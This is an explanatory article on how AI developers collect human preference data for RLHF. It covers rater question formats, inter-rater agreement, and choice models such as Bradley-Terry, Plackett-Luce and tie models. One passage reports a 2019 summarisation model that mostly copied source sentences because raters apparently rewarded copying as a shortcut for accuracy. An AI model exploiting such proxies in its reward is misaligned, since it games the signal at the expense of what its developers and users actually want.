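# Eliciting human preferences for AI training through choices, comparisons and rankings

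## How a rater's choice becomes training data

Developers of AI systems collect human preferences by showing people a few outputs and asking which they like best. The answers become training data that changes how the system behaves. Developers turned to this method because computers have no formula for checking many of the qualities they want in an output, such as faithfulness in a summary or helpfulness in a reply. Most people can still tell a better reply from a worse one, even when they could not have written either. A person who makes these choices is a rater (research papers also use "annotator" and "labeler"), and the outputs shown in one question form the choice set.

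AI systems usually learn from such choices through reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF). The developer fits a model of human preferences to the raters' choices, then trains the system to produce outputs that this model scores highly. Researchers used RLHF on simulated robots and video games before applying it to language models, the systems behind chatbots.

### From prompt to trained system

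Suppose a user tells a chatbot that a houseplant's leaves are turning yellow and asks what to do. The chatbot generates three answers. Answer A names overwatering and poor light as the likely causes and explains how to check for each. Answer B names the same causes in the middle of a long passage of general advice. Answer C only recommends fertiliser. For one rater, A has a value of 1.0, B 0.5 and C 0. Value here means how much an option is worth to a rater, which economists call utility. Nobody observes it directly, so a developer has to infer it from what the rater picks.

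*Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* (Ouyang, Wu and colleagues, 2022) documents the whole process for InstructGPT, a version of OpenAI's GPT-3 trained to follow instructions. The developers started with about 33,000 prompts. Customers had typed four fifths of these into a test page on OpenAI's site, and raters had written the rest. For each prompt, the developers sampled several answers, mostly from versions of the model that had so far learned only from human-written examples. Raters' choices give information only about the kinds of answers they see, so developers like to show them answers from the model in training or a closely related one, as Lambert explains in the online textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*.

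The rater then reads the answers along with the developer's instructions, which can affect even the simplest choice. Ouyang and colleagues told raters to put helpfulness to the user first when collecting training data, but to put truthfulness and harmlessness first in the final evaluation. A rater whose opinions stayed the same could therefore rank the same answers differently in the two phases. If answer A were more helpful than B but contained a small factual error, A would probably win under the training instructions and might lose under the evaluation instructions.

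When a rater picks answer A over answer B, the database stores the prompt, both answers and the choice. It doesn't include the rater's reasons, their hesitation or how much better they thought A was, unless the interface collects that information. Lambert points out that a chosen answer need not be correct, only better than the alternatives shown. If the rater had instead compared B with a worse answer, C, the database would have recorded B as the chosen answer.

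Next, the developer fits a reward model, a network that takes a prompt and an answer and returns a single number. For each comparison (a question with two options, of which the rater picks the better), the training procedure tries to reduce the quantity

loss = −log σ( r(x, chosen answer) − r(x, rejected answer) )

where x is the prompt, r is the network's score, and σ(d) = 1/(1 + e^(−d)) turns a difference in scores into a probability. Suppose that early in training the network scores A at 0.2 and B at 0.6. It then gives the rater's actual choice a probability of only about 40%, the loss is high (0.91), and the next update pushes A's score up and B's score down. The formula rests on the Bradley-Terry model, in which the difference between two values equals the log-odds of preferring one option to the other. Only differences count in it. The values 1.0, 0.5 and 0 would fit the data exactly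 as well as 11, 10.5 and 10, so developers fix the zero point by convention. In InstructGPT, zero was the average score of the answers that raters had written themselves.

In the last step, the system generates answers to prompts, the reward model scores them without human judgement, and a reinforcement learning algorithm makes high-scoring answers more likely. InstructGPT went through 256,000 rounds of this training on about 31,000 prompts. The developers subtracted a penalty from the score whenever the system drifted far from its starting point, because a reward model is unreliable on answers unlike those that raters have seen. Through this training, the rater's choice between two passages about houseplants has some influence on answers about subjects the rater never considered.

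Direct preference optimization, a method from 2023, adjusts the system directly, without a separate reward model, so that chosen answers become more probable relative to rejected ones. It uses the same recorded choices, so any doubt about what those choices mean also applies to it.

### The question formats

The rater in the example could have been asked several different questions about A, B and C. The table shows what the database would record for each question if the rater answered without error.

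| Format | Question to the rater | Record for A, B and C |
|---|---|---|
| Pair | Which of these two is better? | A over B, A over C, B over C (three separate questions) |
| Pair with a strength scale | Which is better, and by how much? | A slightly over B, A clearly over C, B slightly over C |
| Pair with a tie option | Which is better, or are they equal? | A over C; the other two pairs become ties if a gap of 0.5 is too small for this rater to care about |
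| Best of several | Which of these three is best? | A; nothing about B against C |
| Full ranking | Put all three in order. | A, B, C |
| Separate scores | Grade each answer from 1 to 7. | 6, 5 and 4 from a cautious grader; 7, 4 and 1 from one who uses the whole scale |

A simple choice between two responses is quick to make but discards the most information. If a rater sees twice as large a gap between A and C as between A and B, both comparisons still record only which response the rater chose. The reward model can recover the difference only indirectly, from how often raters choose the other response across many comparisons.

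On a strength scale, the rater states directly how much better one response is than the other. Lambert describes a common five-point version with a tie in the middle and an eight-point version that forces the rater to lean one way. Developers often collect this information and then discard most of it. Bai and colleagues (2022) described an early Anthropic dataset of this kind in *Training a Helpful and Harmless Assistant with Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*. According to passages from that paper quoted in *Decoding Alignment* (2025), a survey of how developers document their training, the Anthropic team dropped comparisons in which the rater had expressed only the weakest preference and weighted the rest equally.

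Some evidence suggests that this wastes information. *ResponseRank* (2025) tested several signals of preference strength on MultiPref, a dataset in which four raters judged each comparison and marked their preference as slight or clear. Reward models that used the degree of agreement among the four raters matched the ordinary method on a standard benchmark with about 30% fewer comparisons. Response time, which might be expected to be shorter for easy choices, was of little use. But measuring agreement takes several raters per comparison, so fewer comparisons need not mean less human labour. *Large Language Model Alignment with Complex Feedback* (2026), a survey that has not been peer reviewed, reports contrary evidence. In its analysis of a public dataset from NVIDIA, binary choices alone provided most of the information needed to recover raters' combined preference, and scores and written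 comments added little. Recovering a combined preference is a fairly undemanding target, however, and the survey notes that a developer who wants to know where a chain of reasoning went wrong needs more than a binary choice.

Developers have handled ties differently. In *Deep Reinforcement Learning from Human Preferences* (2017), Christiano, Leike and colleagues let raters mark two options as equally good and counted half a vote for each. They also offered a "cannot compare" button and discarded the pairs marked that way. For InstructGPT, Ouyang and colleagues encouraged raters to record ties but left them out of the training data. If the rater in the example called A and B equal, the 2017 method would pull their scores together, while InstructGPT's reward model would learn nothing from that pair.

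Asking a rater for the best of several answers yields more comparisons from one reading of the prompt. In the example, a single click on A implies two comparisons, A over B and A over C. A ranking (an ordering of three or more options from best to worst) implies more: three comparisons for three answers, six for four and 36 for nine. These comparisons are not independent evidence, because they all come from one person in one sitting. This dependence caused overfitting when Ouyang and colleagues shuffled the comparisons from all rankings into one pool. After a single pass through the pool, the reward model fit its training data too closely and predicted new choices worse. They had to process all the comparisons from one prompt together.

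Two raters with identical values can use a scoring scale differently, as the last row of the table shows. The gaps between separate scores are therefore hard to interpret, even though they make this format appear to record the most. Developers mostly train on relative judgements and keep scores as supplementary information. InstructGPT's raters, for instance, graded every answer from 1 to 7 before ranking the answers, and the reward model was trained on the rankings. The table assumes that people would put A, B and C in the same order under every format, which may not be true of real raters.

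### How the formats arose

In 2017, Christiano and colleagues asked contractors to compare pairs of one- to two-second video clips of a simulated robot moving or a program playing an Atari game. The contractors read a one- or two-sentence task description and took three to five seconds per comparison. With 700 comparisons per task, the robots did nearly as well as robots trained on the true score. The Atari games took 5,500 comparisons each and gave more mixed results. The researchers chose comparisons because they found that people gave these much more consistently than numerical scores.

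Because text takes longer to judge than a two-second clip, Ziegler, Stiennon and colleagues (2019), in *Fine-Tuning Language Models from Human Preferences*, asked raters to choose the best of four texts. About 5,000 such choices were enough to teach a language model to continue stories in a cheerful or a descriptive style. For summaries they collected 60,000 choices, but the trained model mostly copied whole sentences from its source. Raters still preferred its summaries to human-written ones for 96% of Reddit posts and 84% of news articles. These choices did not reflect what the researchers had in mind. The instructions had told raters to penalise inaccuracy but had not mentioned copying, and the researchers suspected that some raters looked for copied sentences as a quick test of accuracy.

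Stiennon, Ouyang and colleagues (2020), in *Learning to summarize from human feedback*, went back to pairs and supervised their raters much more closely. Raters first wrote down what each summary seemed to mean, without seeing the original post, and then marked on a nine-point scale how confident they were that one summary was better. The released dataset holds 64,832 comparisons. Two years later, InstructGPT's developers hired about 40 contractors and had them rank four to nine answers at a time instead of comparing pairs, mainly to collect comparisons faster.

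Anthropic had raters compare only two responses at a time, during their conversations with the model. *Parameter Efficient Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2024) reports that the dataset contains 44,000 comparisons for helpfulness and 42,000 for harmlessness. Bai and colleagues largely let raters decide what "helpful" and "harmful" meant, and roughly 20 people supplied about 80% of the data. When raters were trying to provoke bad behaviour, they had to pick the more harmful response, so a developer who wants a harmless system has to treat the rejected response as the preferred one.

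Published figures for agreement between raters need careful comparison because chance agreement depends on the format. Two people who guess will agree half the time when choosing between two options and a quarter of the time when choosing the best of four. In the 2019 project, the researchers agreed with one another about 60% of the time on four options, and in the 2020 project they agreed 73% of the time on two. *Methodological reflections for AI alignment research using human feedback* (2023) cites both figures as signs that researchers do not necessarily agree on what makes a good summary. A rough correction for guessing, which divides the agreement above chance by the maximum possible agreement above chance, gives almost the same result for both projects, 47% for 2019 and 46% for 2020.

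Agreement between raters and researchers did improve. Ziegler and colleagues agreed with their raters on 38% of the style questions and 46% of the Reddit summaries, or 17% and 28% after correcting for chance agreement. Stiennon and colleagues agreed with theirs 77% of the time, or 54% corrected. The tasks differed, and the later project left out cases where someone was indifferent, but the improvement is too large for those differences alone to explain.

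Stiennon and colleagues defined a good summary by their own judgement. They kept only raters whose agreement with them passed a threshold, gave regular feedback and dismissed the weakest performers. High agreement after this process shows that raters had learned the researchers' standard, as intended, but it is little evidence of what they would have valued without this selection and training. The figure of about 95% agreement that researchers reached among themselves after discussing cases should be read with the caution that *Methodological reflections* urges, because people who have discussed a case no longer judge it independently.

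Selection cannot fully explain why raters agree. InstructGPT's developers screened raters partly for agreement with the developers' own rankings, and these raters agreed with each other 72.6% of the time. A separate group who had taken no screening test agreed 77.3% of the time, so people share a good deal of judgement about answers of this kind. They still disagree on roughly a quarter of comparisons, and most comparisons in Stiennon and colleagues' 2020 dataset had only one rater. Taking the majority view of three raters raised agreement with researchers from 72% to 77%, but the team usually preferred to spend the money on more comparisons.

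### Collection in 2025 and 2026

Less is publicly known about current practice than about these early projects. Lambert, a practitioner, calls data collection one of the most opaque parts of RLHF. He reports that, as of 2026, no open model (one that anyone can download) has been released with all its human preference data and the methods used to collect it. The largest recent public sets are NVIDIA's HelpSteer2-Preference and HelpSteer3-Preference. Lambert's account is general and does not review each developer's documents, so it cannot show that any particular company has published nothing on the subject.

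By one account, developers buy preference data from specialised vendors, who employ professional raters and plan their workforce weeks ahead. A small contract costs around $500,000 and may run for six weeks, with weekly deliveries. Buyer and vendor agree on long instructions full of special cases, and the buyer expects to discard a larger share of the early batches than of later ones. The default terms often forbid the buyer to publish the results, which is one reason so little data is open.

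Ordinary users have become raters too. Chatbots sometimes show them two answers and ask which is better, or attach thumbs-up and thumbs-down buttons to a single answer. Some companies train on these ratings and others use them only to compare models, and users may well not know how theirs will be used.

AI models now provide some of the feedback that human raters used to provide. In Anthropic's Constitutional AI, for example, a model criticises and compares answers using principles written by people. Many teams new to RLHF skip human data entirely and use such AI feedback or a ready-made reward model. Where a computer can check the answer, as in mathematics or programming, a developer can label the correct answer as chosen and the incorrect one as rejected without asking a rater. Human effort has moved partly to writing prompts and to tasks that are still hard for the best models. However,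 *Large Language Model Alignment with Complex Feedback* still describes human annotation as the gold standard for capturing human values, and it finds that most large training pipelines rely mainly on binary preference labels, whatever their source.

Lambert says the balance between human and AI preferences in the latest models is unknown. He also asks who the professional raters are and how their working conditions affect their choices. Outsiders cannot answer these questions for most commercial systems.

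### What a choice reveals

All of these pipelines treat the pick of A over B as evidence about the rater, but researchers differ on what it is evidence of. One view is that the rater already had a stable value for each answer, and the pick is a noisy measurement of the difference. Another is that the pick depends on the options shown, so adding or removing answer C could change how A compares with B. Some researchers hold that the rater had no settled preference between two passages about houseplants before being asked, and that the question helped create one. Finally, the rater may pick A to influence how the chatbot trained on that choice will behave.

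## The view that a choice is a noisy reading of a stable value

RLHF in its usual form assumes that raters already hold a value for each answer, and that their choices show, with some error, which answer they value more. Any single choice may be a mistake, but over many choices the errors average out and a developer can recover the values. Psychologists worked out the mathematics of this idea in the 1920s, and economists later used it to forecast demand for things that did not yet exist.

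The view can account for how often raters disagree. Suppose two raters have the same values, and each independently picks the better answer 84% of the time. They agree when both are right or both are wrong, which happens in 0.84² + 0.16², or 73%, of comparisons. InstructGPT's raters agreed with each other 72.6% of the time, so error could explain all of their disagreement. But real differences between raters could produce the same figure.

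### From errors to choice probabilities

Random utility models start from the rater's impression of each answer, which is the answer's value plus an error:

impression of A = v(A) + ε(A)

The rater picks the answer that makes the best impression. The error covers whatever varies from one judgement to the next, such as a skimmed sentence or a lapse of attention. To turn values into choice probabilities, a modeller has to assume a distribution for these errors.

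In 1927 the psychologist Louis Thurstone assumed that they follow the normal distribution, the familiar bell curve. If each error has standard deviation s, the difference between two independent errors is also normal, with standard deviation s√2. Answer A wins unless the errors favour B by more than the gap in values, so

P(A over B) = Φ( (v(A) − v(B)) / (s√2) )

where Φ is the cumulative normal distribution. With s = 1 and the values from the houseplant example (1.0 for A, 0.5 for B and 0 for C), A beats B 64% of the time.

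The models that developers use today assume a different distribution, the Gumbel, in which an error stays below t with probability exp(−e^(−t)). It looks like a bell curve with a longer tail on the right. Its advantage is that it gives a simple formula for any number of options. To see why, take T = e^(−impression) for each answer. The best impression has the smallest T. With Gumbel errors, the probability that T exceeds t is exp(−t·e^v), which also describes the waiting time for an alarm clock that rings at random at an average rate of e^v. The rater's choice is therefore equivalent to a race between clocks, and each clock's chance of ringing first is its share of the total rate:

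P(A first among A, B and C) = e^v(A) / ( e^v(A) + e^v(B) + e^v(C) )

Economists call this the multinomial logit model. With two options, it reduces to σ(v(A) − v(B)), the Bradley-Terry model, which Ralph Bradley and Milton Terry published in 1952. *Aligning Large Language Models with Human Feedback* (Zeng, Viano and colleagues, 2026) presents the same derivation of the logistic formula from Gumbel errors as the basis of reward modelling.

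In the example, e^1.0 is 2.72, e^0.5 is 1.65 and e^0 is 1. Answer A beats B with probability 2.72/4.37, or 0.62, and beats C with probability 2.72/3.72, or 0.73. When the rater sees all three, A comes first with probability 2.72/5.37, or 0.51, B with 0.31 and C with 0.19.

The same race gives the probability of a whole ranking. These clocks have no memory, so once A's clock has rung, B's and C's behave as if they had just started. The rater in effect picks the best answer, then the best of the rest:

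P(A, B, C) = e^v(A) / ( e^v(A) + e^v(B) + e^v(C) ) × e^v(B) / ( e^v(B) + e^v(C) )

This is the Plackett-Luce model, and here it gives 0.51 × 0.62, or 0.32, so even a rater with perfectly stable values would produce the correct order only about a third of the time. Rankings and pairwise comparisons are consistent under this model. The probabilities of the three rankings that place A above B add up to 0.62, which is also the probability of choosing A over B in a separate comparison.

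These formulas could fit raters' choices well even if raters don't make random errors. Zeng and colleagues describe how the same probabilities can arise when people deliberately spread their choices over several options because always settling on one has drawbacks, such as the effort of processing information.

### Luce's axiom and McFadden's forecast

The mathematical psychologist R. Duncan Luce reached the formula in 1959 without assuming anything about errors. His choice axiom implies that each option has a fixed weight, and that people choose an option with a probability equal to its share of the total weight in the choice set. With two options, this gives the Bradley-Terry model, as *Davidson-Luce model for multi-item choice with ties* (2019) explains. The weights correspond to e^v in the random utility models.

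The axiom includes independence of irrelevant alternatives (IIA), the assumption that the odds between two options stay the same when other options are added or removed. The odds of A against B are 0.62 to 0.38 when only those two are offered and 0.51 to 0.31 when C is added, a ratio of about 1.65 both times. Real choices sometimes violate this assumption, but where it holds, a developer can learn about A and B from questions that also include other answers.

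The economist Daniel McFadden combined Luce's formula with random utility to create a practical method. His *Conditional Logit Analysis of Qualitative Choice Behavior* (1972), published as a book chapter in 1974, models the choices of individual people. It treats an option's value as dependent on its attributes, such as the cost of a trip or the wait for a bus, instead of giving each option a separate value. The researcher estimates from people's choices how much each attribute matters, and can then predict the value of an option that nobody has yet been offered. A reward model does the same when it scores a new answer.

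McFadden tested the method on the Bay Area Rapid Transit system (BART), a railway then under construction around San Francisco. He surveyed travellers in 1972 and 1973, before many of them could ride it to work. He recalled in ACCESS Magazine that the official forecast was for BART to carry about 15% of work trips, while his team forecast 6.3%. When the team interviewed the same people again in 1975, BART's share was 6.2%.

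This is impressive evidence that choices among existing options can predict choices that include a new one. McFadden added that the team was partly right for the wrong reasons. It had overestimated both how far people would walk to public transport and how many would keep taking the bus. Errors like these can cancel out in a total. They matter more to an AI developer than to a transport planner, because a reward model has to rank individual answers correctly, and an overestimate for one answer doesn't make up for an underestimate for another.

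### From choices back to values

To estimate values, a developer applies the formula in reverse. If A wins 62 of 100 comparisons with B, the observed odds are 62 to 38 and the estimated gap is ln(62/38), or about 0.49, compared with the example's true gap of 0.5. The usual approximation gives a wide 95% confidence interval, from 0.09 to 0.89. With 10,000 comparisons and the same win rate, the interval narrows to between 0.45 and 0.53.

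The assumption of stable values can also be tested, because the gap between A and C should equal the gap between A and B plus the gap between B and C. If A beats B in 62 of 100 comparisons and B beats C at the same rate, the gap between A and C should be about 0.98, and A should beat C about 73 times in 100. With nine answers, eight gaps should determine the win rates of all 36 pairs. A developer with enough repeated comparisons could check whether any set of values fits them all, though few would pay for so many judgements of the same answers.

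The calculation fails if A wins all 100 comparisons, because the estimated gap is then infinite. More generally, if some group of answers never loses to an answer outside it, no finite and unique set of values fits best. Penalising extreme values can keep the estimates finite, as in *Ranking in the generalized Bradley-Terry models when the strong connection condition fails* (2014). One-sided results are normal in RLHF, where most pairs get a single judgement and most answers appear under only one prompt, so a table with a separate value for every answer would be useless.

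Developers avoid the problem by replacing the table with a network. The estimation principle stays the same. Let d be the gap between A and B in a table. The log-probability of the hundred recorded choices is

62 · log σ(d) + 38 · log σ(−d)

and the best estimate is the d that makes this as large as possible. Setting the derivative to zero gives 62 · (1 − σ(d)) = 38 · σ(d). It follows that σ(d) = 0.62 and d = ln(62/38), the estimate already found. If the developer reverses the sign, averages over all comparisons and lets a network supply the values, the result is the reward-model loss given earlier: −log σ of the gap between the chosen and the rejected answer's scores.

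Each comparison moves the gap between the two scores toward the observed outcome, by an amount equal to the probability the network gave the other outcome. Suppose A wins 62 of 100 comparisons. Once the network predicts a 62% win rate for A, each win raises the gap by 0.38 and each loss lowers it by 0.62. The total increase equals the total decrease, so the gap stops changing.

When scores are kept in a table, a judgement between A and B changes only their two scores. In a network, it changes weights that also determine the scores of other answers, which is why a single judgement per pair can be enough. The network can learn from thousands of prompts that raters like an answer to name the likely cause of a problem, then apply this to a question about houseplants. This relies on the additional assumption that the network picks up the features raters responded to. Otherwise, its scores won't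 approach the raters' values, even if raters do hold stable ones.

### The zero point and the scale

A developer cannot learn some facts about raters' values, however many choices it collects. The simplest is the zero point. Zeng and colleagues note that the best-fitting reward is unique only if the developer fixes the value of one reference answer.

Since raters compare answers to the same prompt, every prompt has its own undetermined zero point. A score of 3 for the houseplant answer and 1 for an answer about tax does not mean that raters would value the first more. Direct preference optimization (DPO) takes advantage of this. It writes the value of an answer as

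r(x, y) = β · log( π(y|x) / π_ref(y|x) ) + β · log Z(x)

where π is the probability that the system in training gives to the answer, π_ref is the probability before this training, and β sets the strength of the penalty for drifting. The last term is very hard to compute, but it depends only on the prompt and cancels when two answers to that prompt are subtracted.

The scale is also undetermined, because it cannot be separated from the size of the errors. Values of 2.0, 1.0 and 0 with errors twice as large would produce the same choices as 1.0, 0.5 and 0. *Human Preference Models*, a set of Stanford lecture slides by Koyejo, describes the common remedy of standardising the variance of the errors, which puts every estimated value in units of error. If A's win rate against B fell from 62% to 56%, the estimated gap would halve to 0.24, which could mean that the raters cared half as much about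 the difference or that their errors were twice as large.

Getting every score wrong by the same factor does little harm in training, because changing β can correct it. With the usual penalty, the ideal trained system produces each answer with a probability proportional to π_ref(y|x) · e^(r/β). If A and B were equally likely at the start and β is 1, a score gap of 0.5 makes A 1.65 times as likely as B. Doubling all the scores would raise this ratio to 2.72, and doubling β would return it to 1.65. Kallus (2025), in *Semiparametric Preference Optimization*, shows more generally that once a developer has decided how far the system may drift, only the relative sizes of the score gaps between answers to the same prompt matter.

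The common scale is a problem because raters probably make more errors when judging long medical answers than short jokes. The reward model then learns smaller gaps between the medical answers, so training will put less weight on them, even if the raters cared about them more. The developer could not detect this from the choices alone.

### Ties

The Bradley-Terry model gives ties a probability of zero. *A Statistical Framework for Ranking LLM-Based Chatbots* (2024) points out that people often call two chatbots equal. Developers who offer a tie option therefore need a model that allows ties.

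One solution is a threshold. The rater forms an impression of each answer and declares a tie if the difference between the impressions is too small to notice. The statisticians Glenn and David added such a threshold to Thurstone's model in 1960, and Rao and Kupper did the same for Bradley-Terry in 1967. If d is the gap in values and δ the threshold, then

P(A wins) = σ(d − δ)
P(B wins) = σ(−d − δ)

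and the remaining probability goes to a tie. With a gap of 0.5 and a threshold of 0.5, A wins 50% of the time, B wins 27% and the rater declares a tie in 23%. Ties become rarer as the gap grows, and a threshold of zero gives back the Bradley-Terry model. *Scalable Bayesian Inference for Bradley--Terry Models with Ties* (2024) applies the same formula to judges who compared city wards by their rates of honour-based abuse and could not always tell them apart.

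The threshold model conflicts with Luce's axiom, because allowing ties changes the odds of a win for A against a win for B from 1.65 to 1.86 (50 to 27). In 1970 Davidson proposed an alternative that preserves the axiom. He gave ties a weight proportional to the geometric mean of the two options' weights, which keeps the odds between A and B among decisive answers at 1.65. *On Extending Direct Preference Optimization to Accommodate Ties* (2024) builds both models into DPO. Tied pairs can then be used as training data, because under both models a tie is most likely when the two scores are close.

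The shortcuts described earlier, counting a tie as half a vote for each side or discarding it, don't use such a model. The running example shows how much the choice between them can matter. The table gives the gap that each shortcut would estimate from unlimited data when the true gap is 0.5. Davidson's model is set to produce as many ties between equal answers as the threshold model does.

| How ties arise | Estimate if ties count as half a vote each | Estimate if ties are discarded |
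|---|---|---|
| Threshold model | 0.47 | 0.62 |
| Davidson's model | 0.38 | 0.50 |

Neither shortcut is accurate under both models. Discarding ties gives the correct gap if Davidson's model holds, but overstates it by about a quarter if raters follow a threshold. Counting ties as half votes gives nearly the correct gap under a threshold, but understates it under Davidson's model. *The existence of maximum likelihood estimates in the Bradley-Terry model* accepts half votes as a practical method for estimating strengths, but not for estimating probabilities. To find out which shortcut suits their raters, developers would have to keep the ties and compare how well the two models fit.

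The threshold idea extends to answers such as "slightly better" and "much better". Koyejo describes the ordered logit model, in which cut-off points divide the scale of impressions into one region for each answer. *Interpretable Feature Discovery from Unstructured Data Using LLMs and Statistical Choice Models* (2026) notes that the Rao-Kupper model is the special case with two cut-offs at equal distances from zero. A strength scale therefore fits the view, as long as "slightly" means roughly the same size of gap to every rater.

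### What rankings and top-k choices add

One comparison gives little information about a rater's values. *Learning Preferences for Interactive Autonomy* (Bıyık, 2022), a thesis on robots that learn from people, treats this as the main weakness of comparisons and studies richer questions, including best-of-many choices and rankings. A comparison has two possible outcomes, a best-of-five choice has five, and a full ranking of five answers has 120. A top-k choice, in which the rater orders only the best k answers, lies between a best-of-many choice and a full ranking.

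InstructGPT's developers split every ranking into pairs. Under the Plackett-Luce model, splitting should not bias the estimates, because the odds of choosing answer A over answer B are the same at every stage of the ranking. But it exaggerates the amount of evidence, since the 36 comparisons from a ranking of nine answers come from only eight successive choices.

*Beyond Pairwise* (Tang and Feng, 2025) tests whether a language model learns more when its loss uses the ranking formula directly. Llama-3-8B-Instruct, an open model from Meta, generated several answers to each prompt in UltraFeedback, a public dataset. A reward model then chose or ranked the answers in place of human raters. Another AI model, GPT-4.1-mini, judged the trained systems on two standard benchmarks, AlpacaEval 2 and Arena-Hard, and on held-out UltraFeedback prompts. The figures below are win rates against reference answers,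 in per cent. The first column corrects for answer length, since judges tend to favour long answers.

| Choice model and training data | AlpacaEval, length-controlled | AlpacaEval, raw | Arena-Hard | UltraFeedback |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before training | 24.8 | 24.4 | 23.6 | 42.5 |
| Bradley-Terry (ordinary DPO), pairs | 41.2 | 40.2 | 32.6 | 62.4 |
| Bradley-Terry (DPO), top-2 choices split into all pairs | 33.0 | 38.5 | 29.6 | 52.0 |
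| Multinomial logit, best answer | 41.3 | 48.1 | 35.6 | 64.6 |
| Plackett-Luce, top-2 choices | 40.1 | 47.7 | 35.8 | 64.0 |
| Mallows, pairs | 39.3 | 48.7 | 36.5 | 66.3 |
| Mallows, best answer | 39.2 | 51.2 | 36.3 | 67.6 |
| Mallows, top-2 choices | 42.0 | 53.0 | 37.2 | 68.9 |

The clearest result is that, with the same top-2 choices, using the Plackett-Luce loss beat splitting the choices into pairs by 6 to 12 points on every measure. Lost information probably explains only part of the gap, because the split pairs also did worse than ordinary DPO, which trained on fewer comparisons. Using the same ranking repeatedly may have harmed the training itself, much as pooled comparisons made InstructGPT's reward model overfit.

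The case for collecting rankings at all is weaker. Under the logit models, knowing the second-best answer added nothing to knowing the best one. Tang and Feng emphasise that their best method beat IPO, which they count as the strongest baseline outside their framework, by 19.5 points on raw AlpacaEval and 4.0 points on the length-controlled version. DPO, which they class as a special case of their framework, is the more demanding comparison. Their method beat it by 12.8 points on the raw score but only 0.7 on the length-controlled one, so much of the improvement may come from longer answers. SimPO, another pairwise method, had the highest length-controlled score, at 44.2. On the same measure, DPO led the best ranking method by 58.0 to 55.6 when the base model was changed to Google's Gemma-2-9B-it, but the ranking method led by 29.6 to 23.3 on Mistral-7B-Instruct.

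Longer rankings did not help much either. When the reward model ordered the best one, two, three or four of five answers, the Mallows method's raw AlpacaEval scores were 51.2, 53.0, 52.6 and 51.1, with a standard error of about 1.7. Tang and Feng suggest that the lower places are hard to tell apart and add noise. They recommend small choice sets and short rankings. This advice is plausible for human raters too, but Tang and Feng did not measure how long people would take or how many mistakes people would make.

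The success of the Mallows model bears on what a choice measures, because the model uses only the order of the answers. In a comparison, the better answer wins with a probability that depends on the prompt but not on how much better the answer is. If people behaved like this, win rates would not measure the size of a gap, and the calculation that turned 62 wins into 0.49 would be meaningless. But the choices in this experiment came from a reward model, which gives an answer the same score every time, so its choices do not become less consistent when two answers are close, as people's do. The results show which loss trains a language model well on such data, but they are not evidence about how human raters make errors.

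### When the logistic curve is wrong

The logistic formula depends on Gumbel errors, and nobody has a strong reason to think that raters' errors follow that distribution. For close comparisons the assumption hardly matters. If Thurstone's model is scaled to give A the same 62% chance against B, it gives A a 73.4% chance against C, compared with 73.1% under Bradley-Terry. The predictions differ much more when the gap is large. At a gap of 5, the worse answer wins about once in 150 comparisons under Bradley-Terry and about once in 1,100 under the rescaled Thurstone model. One careless click on an obvious comparison therefore influences the estimates much more under Thurstone's model.

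Other curves could cause larger errors. Kallus treats the link function, the curve that turns a gap in values into a probability of choice, as unknown. The most distorted curve in his simulations is almost flat for small gaps and then rises steeply. A gap of 1 gives the better answer a 56% chance of being chosen, and a gap of 2 gives it 94%. Under the logistic formula, these win rates would imply gaps of 0.24 and 2.76, so the second gap would look more than eleven times as large as the first when it is only twice as large. Raters could easily produce a curve of this shape, for instance if they gave a bonus of 1.5 to whichever answer appeared on the left and the interface placed the answers at random.

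With enough repeated comparisons of two answers, the better one would still win more than half the time, so their estimated order would be correct. But the estimated gap in value between them would be wrong, and how strongly training favours one answer over another depends on that gap. A network fitted to many distorted gaps at once may get some of the orders wrong too.

Semiparametric methods estimate the link along with the values. This is possible because gaps add up. If A is one unit better than B, and B is one unit better than C, then A is two units better than C. Under the distorted curve, a developer who assumed the logistic formula would find gaps of 0.24 between A and B, 0.24 between B and C, and 2.76 between A and C. The first two sum to 0.48, not 2.76, so the formula must be wrong, and the developer can search for a curve under which the gaps add up. Kallus proves that if prompts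 have at least three possible answers with sufficiently varied gaps, this requirement determines the gaps up to a common scale, which is enough for training.

He proposes three ways to train a system without assuming a link:

- Profiling finds, for each candidate system, the rising curve that best fits the recorded choices, and then keeps the system whose best curve fits most closely.
- Orthogonalisation estimates the curve by a smooth regression of choices on gaps. Its design ensures that small errors in the curve have only a very small effect on the trained system.
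- Ranking avoids the curve altogether. It looks for gaps that are larger in comparisons the first answer won than in comparisons it lost.

In a simulation with 1,000 comparisons, repeated 1,000 times, all the methods performed well when the logistic link was correct. DPO deteriorated as the true link moved further from the logistic form. Profiling was less effective overall but hardly deteriorated, and orthogonalisation did best throughout. The ranking method also deteriorated under strong distortion, because its practical version uses a logistic loss to make the optimisation feasible. In a small test on the language model Qwen3-0.6B, the semiparametric methods again held up better than DPO under a distorted link. This time ranking was the most stable of the three, and the other two were noisy. Kallus repeated this test only four times and advises reading the result qualitatively.

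Both experiments used simulated choices with a link that Kallus had chosen. They show that a wrong link can harm training and that the harm is avoidable. A developer would need human comparisons to find out how far real raters depart from the logistic curve. Some researchers instead question the quantity that goes into the curve. They replace the value of an outcome with regret, a measure of how far behaviour falls short of the best available.

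Kallus's methods also keep the assumption that errors have the same distribution in every comparison. If people make more errors comparing long medical answers than short jokes, no single curve describes both kinds of comparison. Econometricians have studied a weaker assumption, under which errors may vary in size between comparisons as long as they are equally likely to favour either answer. Kallus explains that under this assumption choices still show which of two answers is better, but for anything as flexible as a language model they generally no longer show by how much.

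## Deciding which options raters compare

If raters' choices are noisy measurements of stable values, a developer can select the options to compare purely for efficiency. Raters' time is expensive, and some comparisons narrow down the values more than others. The developer can plan the comparisons in advance, which statisticians call optimal design, or pick each one based on earlier answers, which is called active learning.

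The original RLHF method used active learning. Several reward models scored the candidate pairs, and the developers asked raters to compare the pairs on which the models' scores differed most (*Efficient Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback via Bayesian Preference Inference*, 2025). Choosing pairs at random has since become the usual practice, according to *Maximizing the efficiency of human feedback in AI alignment* (Chouliaras and Chatzopoulos, 2025).

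### What one comparison can teach

Suppose that raters value houseplant answers by the number of likely causes they explain. Each cause adds an unknown amount w to an answer's value, and the developer wants to estimate w. Fisher information measures how precisely a comparison can be expected to pin it down. Under the Bradley-Terry model,

information = p(1 − p) × (x(A) − x(B))²

where p is the probability that A wins and x is the feature, here the number of causes explained. The information from independent comparisons adds up, and the standard error of the estimate is roughly one divided by the square root of the total. If the unknown is the gap between two answers, the feature difference counts as 1. A hundred comparisons with a 62% win rate then give 100 × 0.62 × 0.38, or 23.6, and a standard error of 0.21. The interval from 0.09 to 0.89 calculated earlier comes from this figure.

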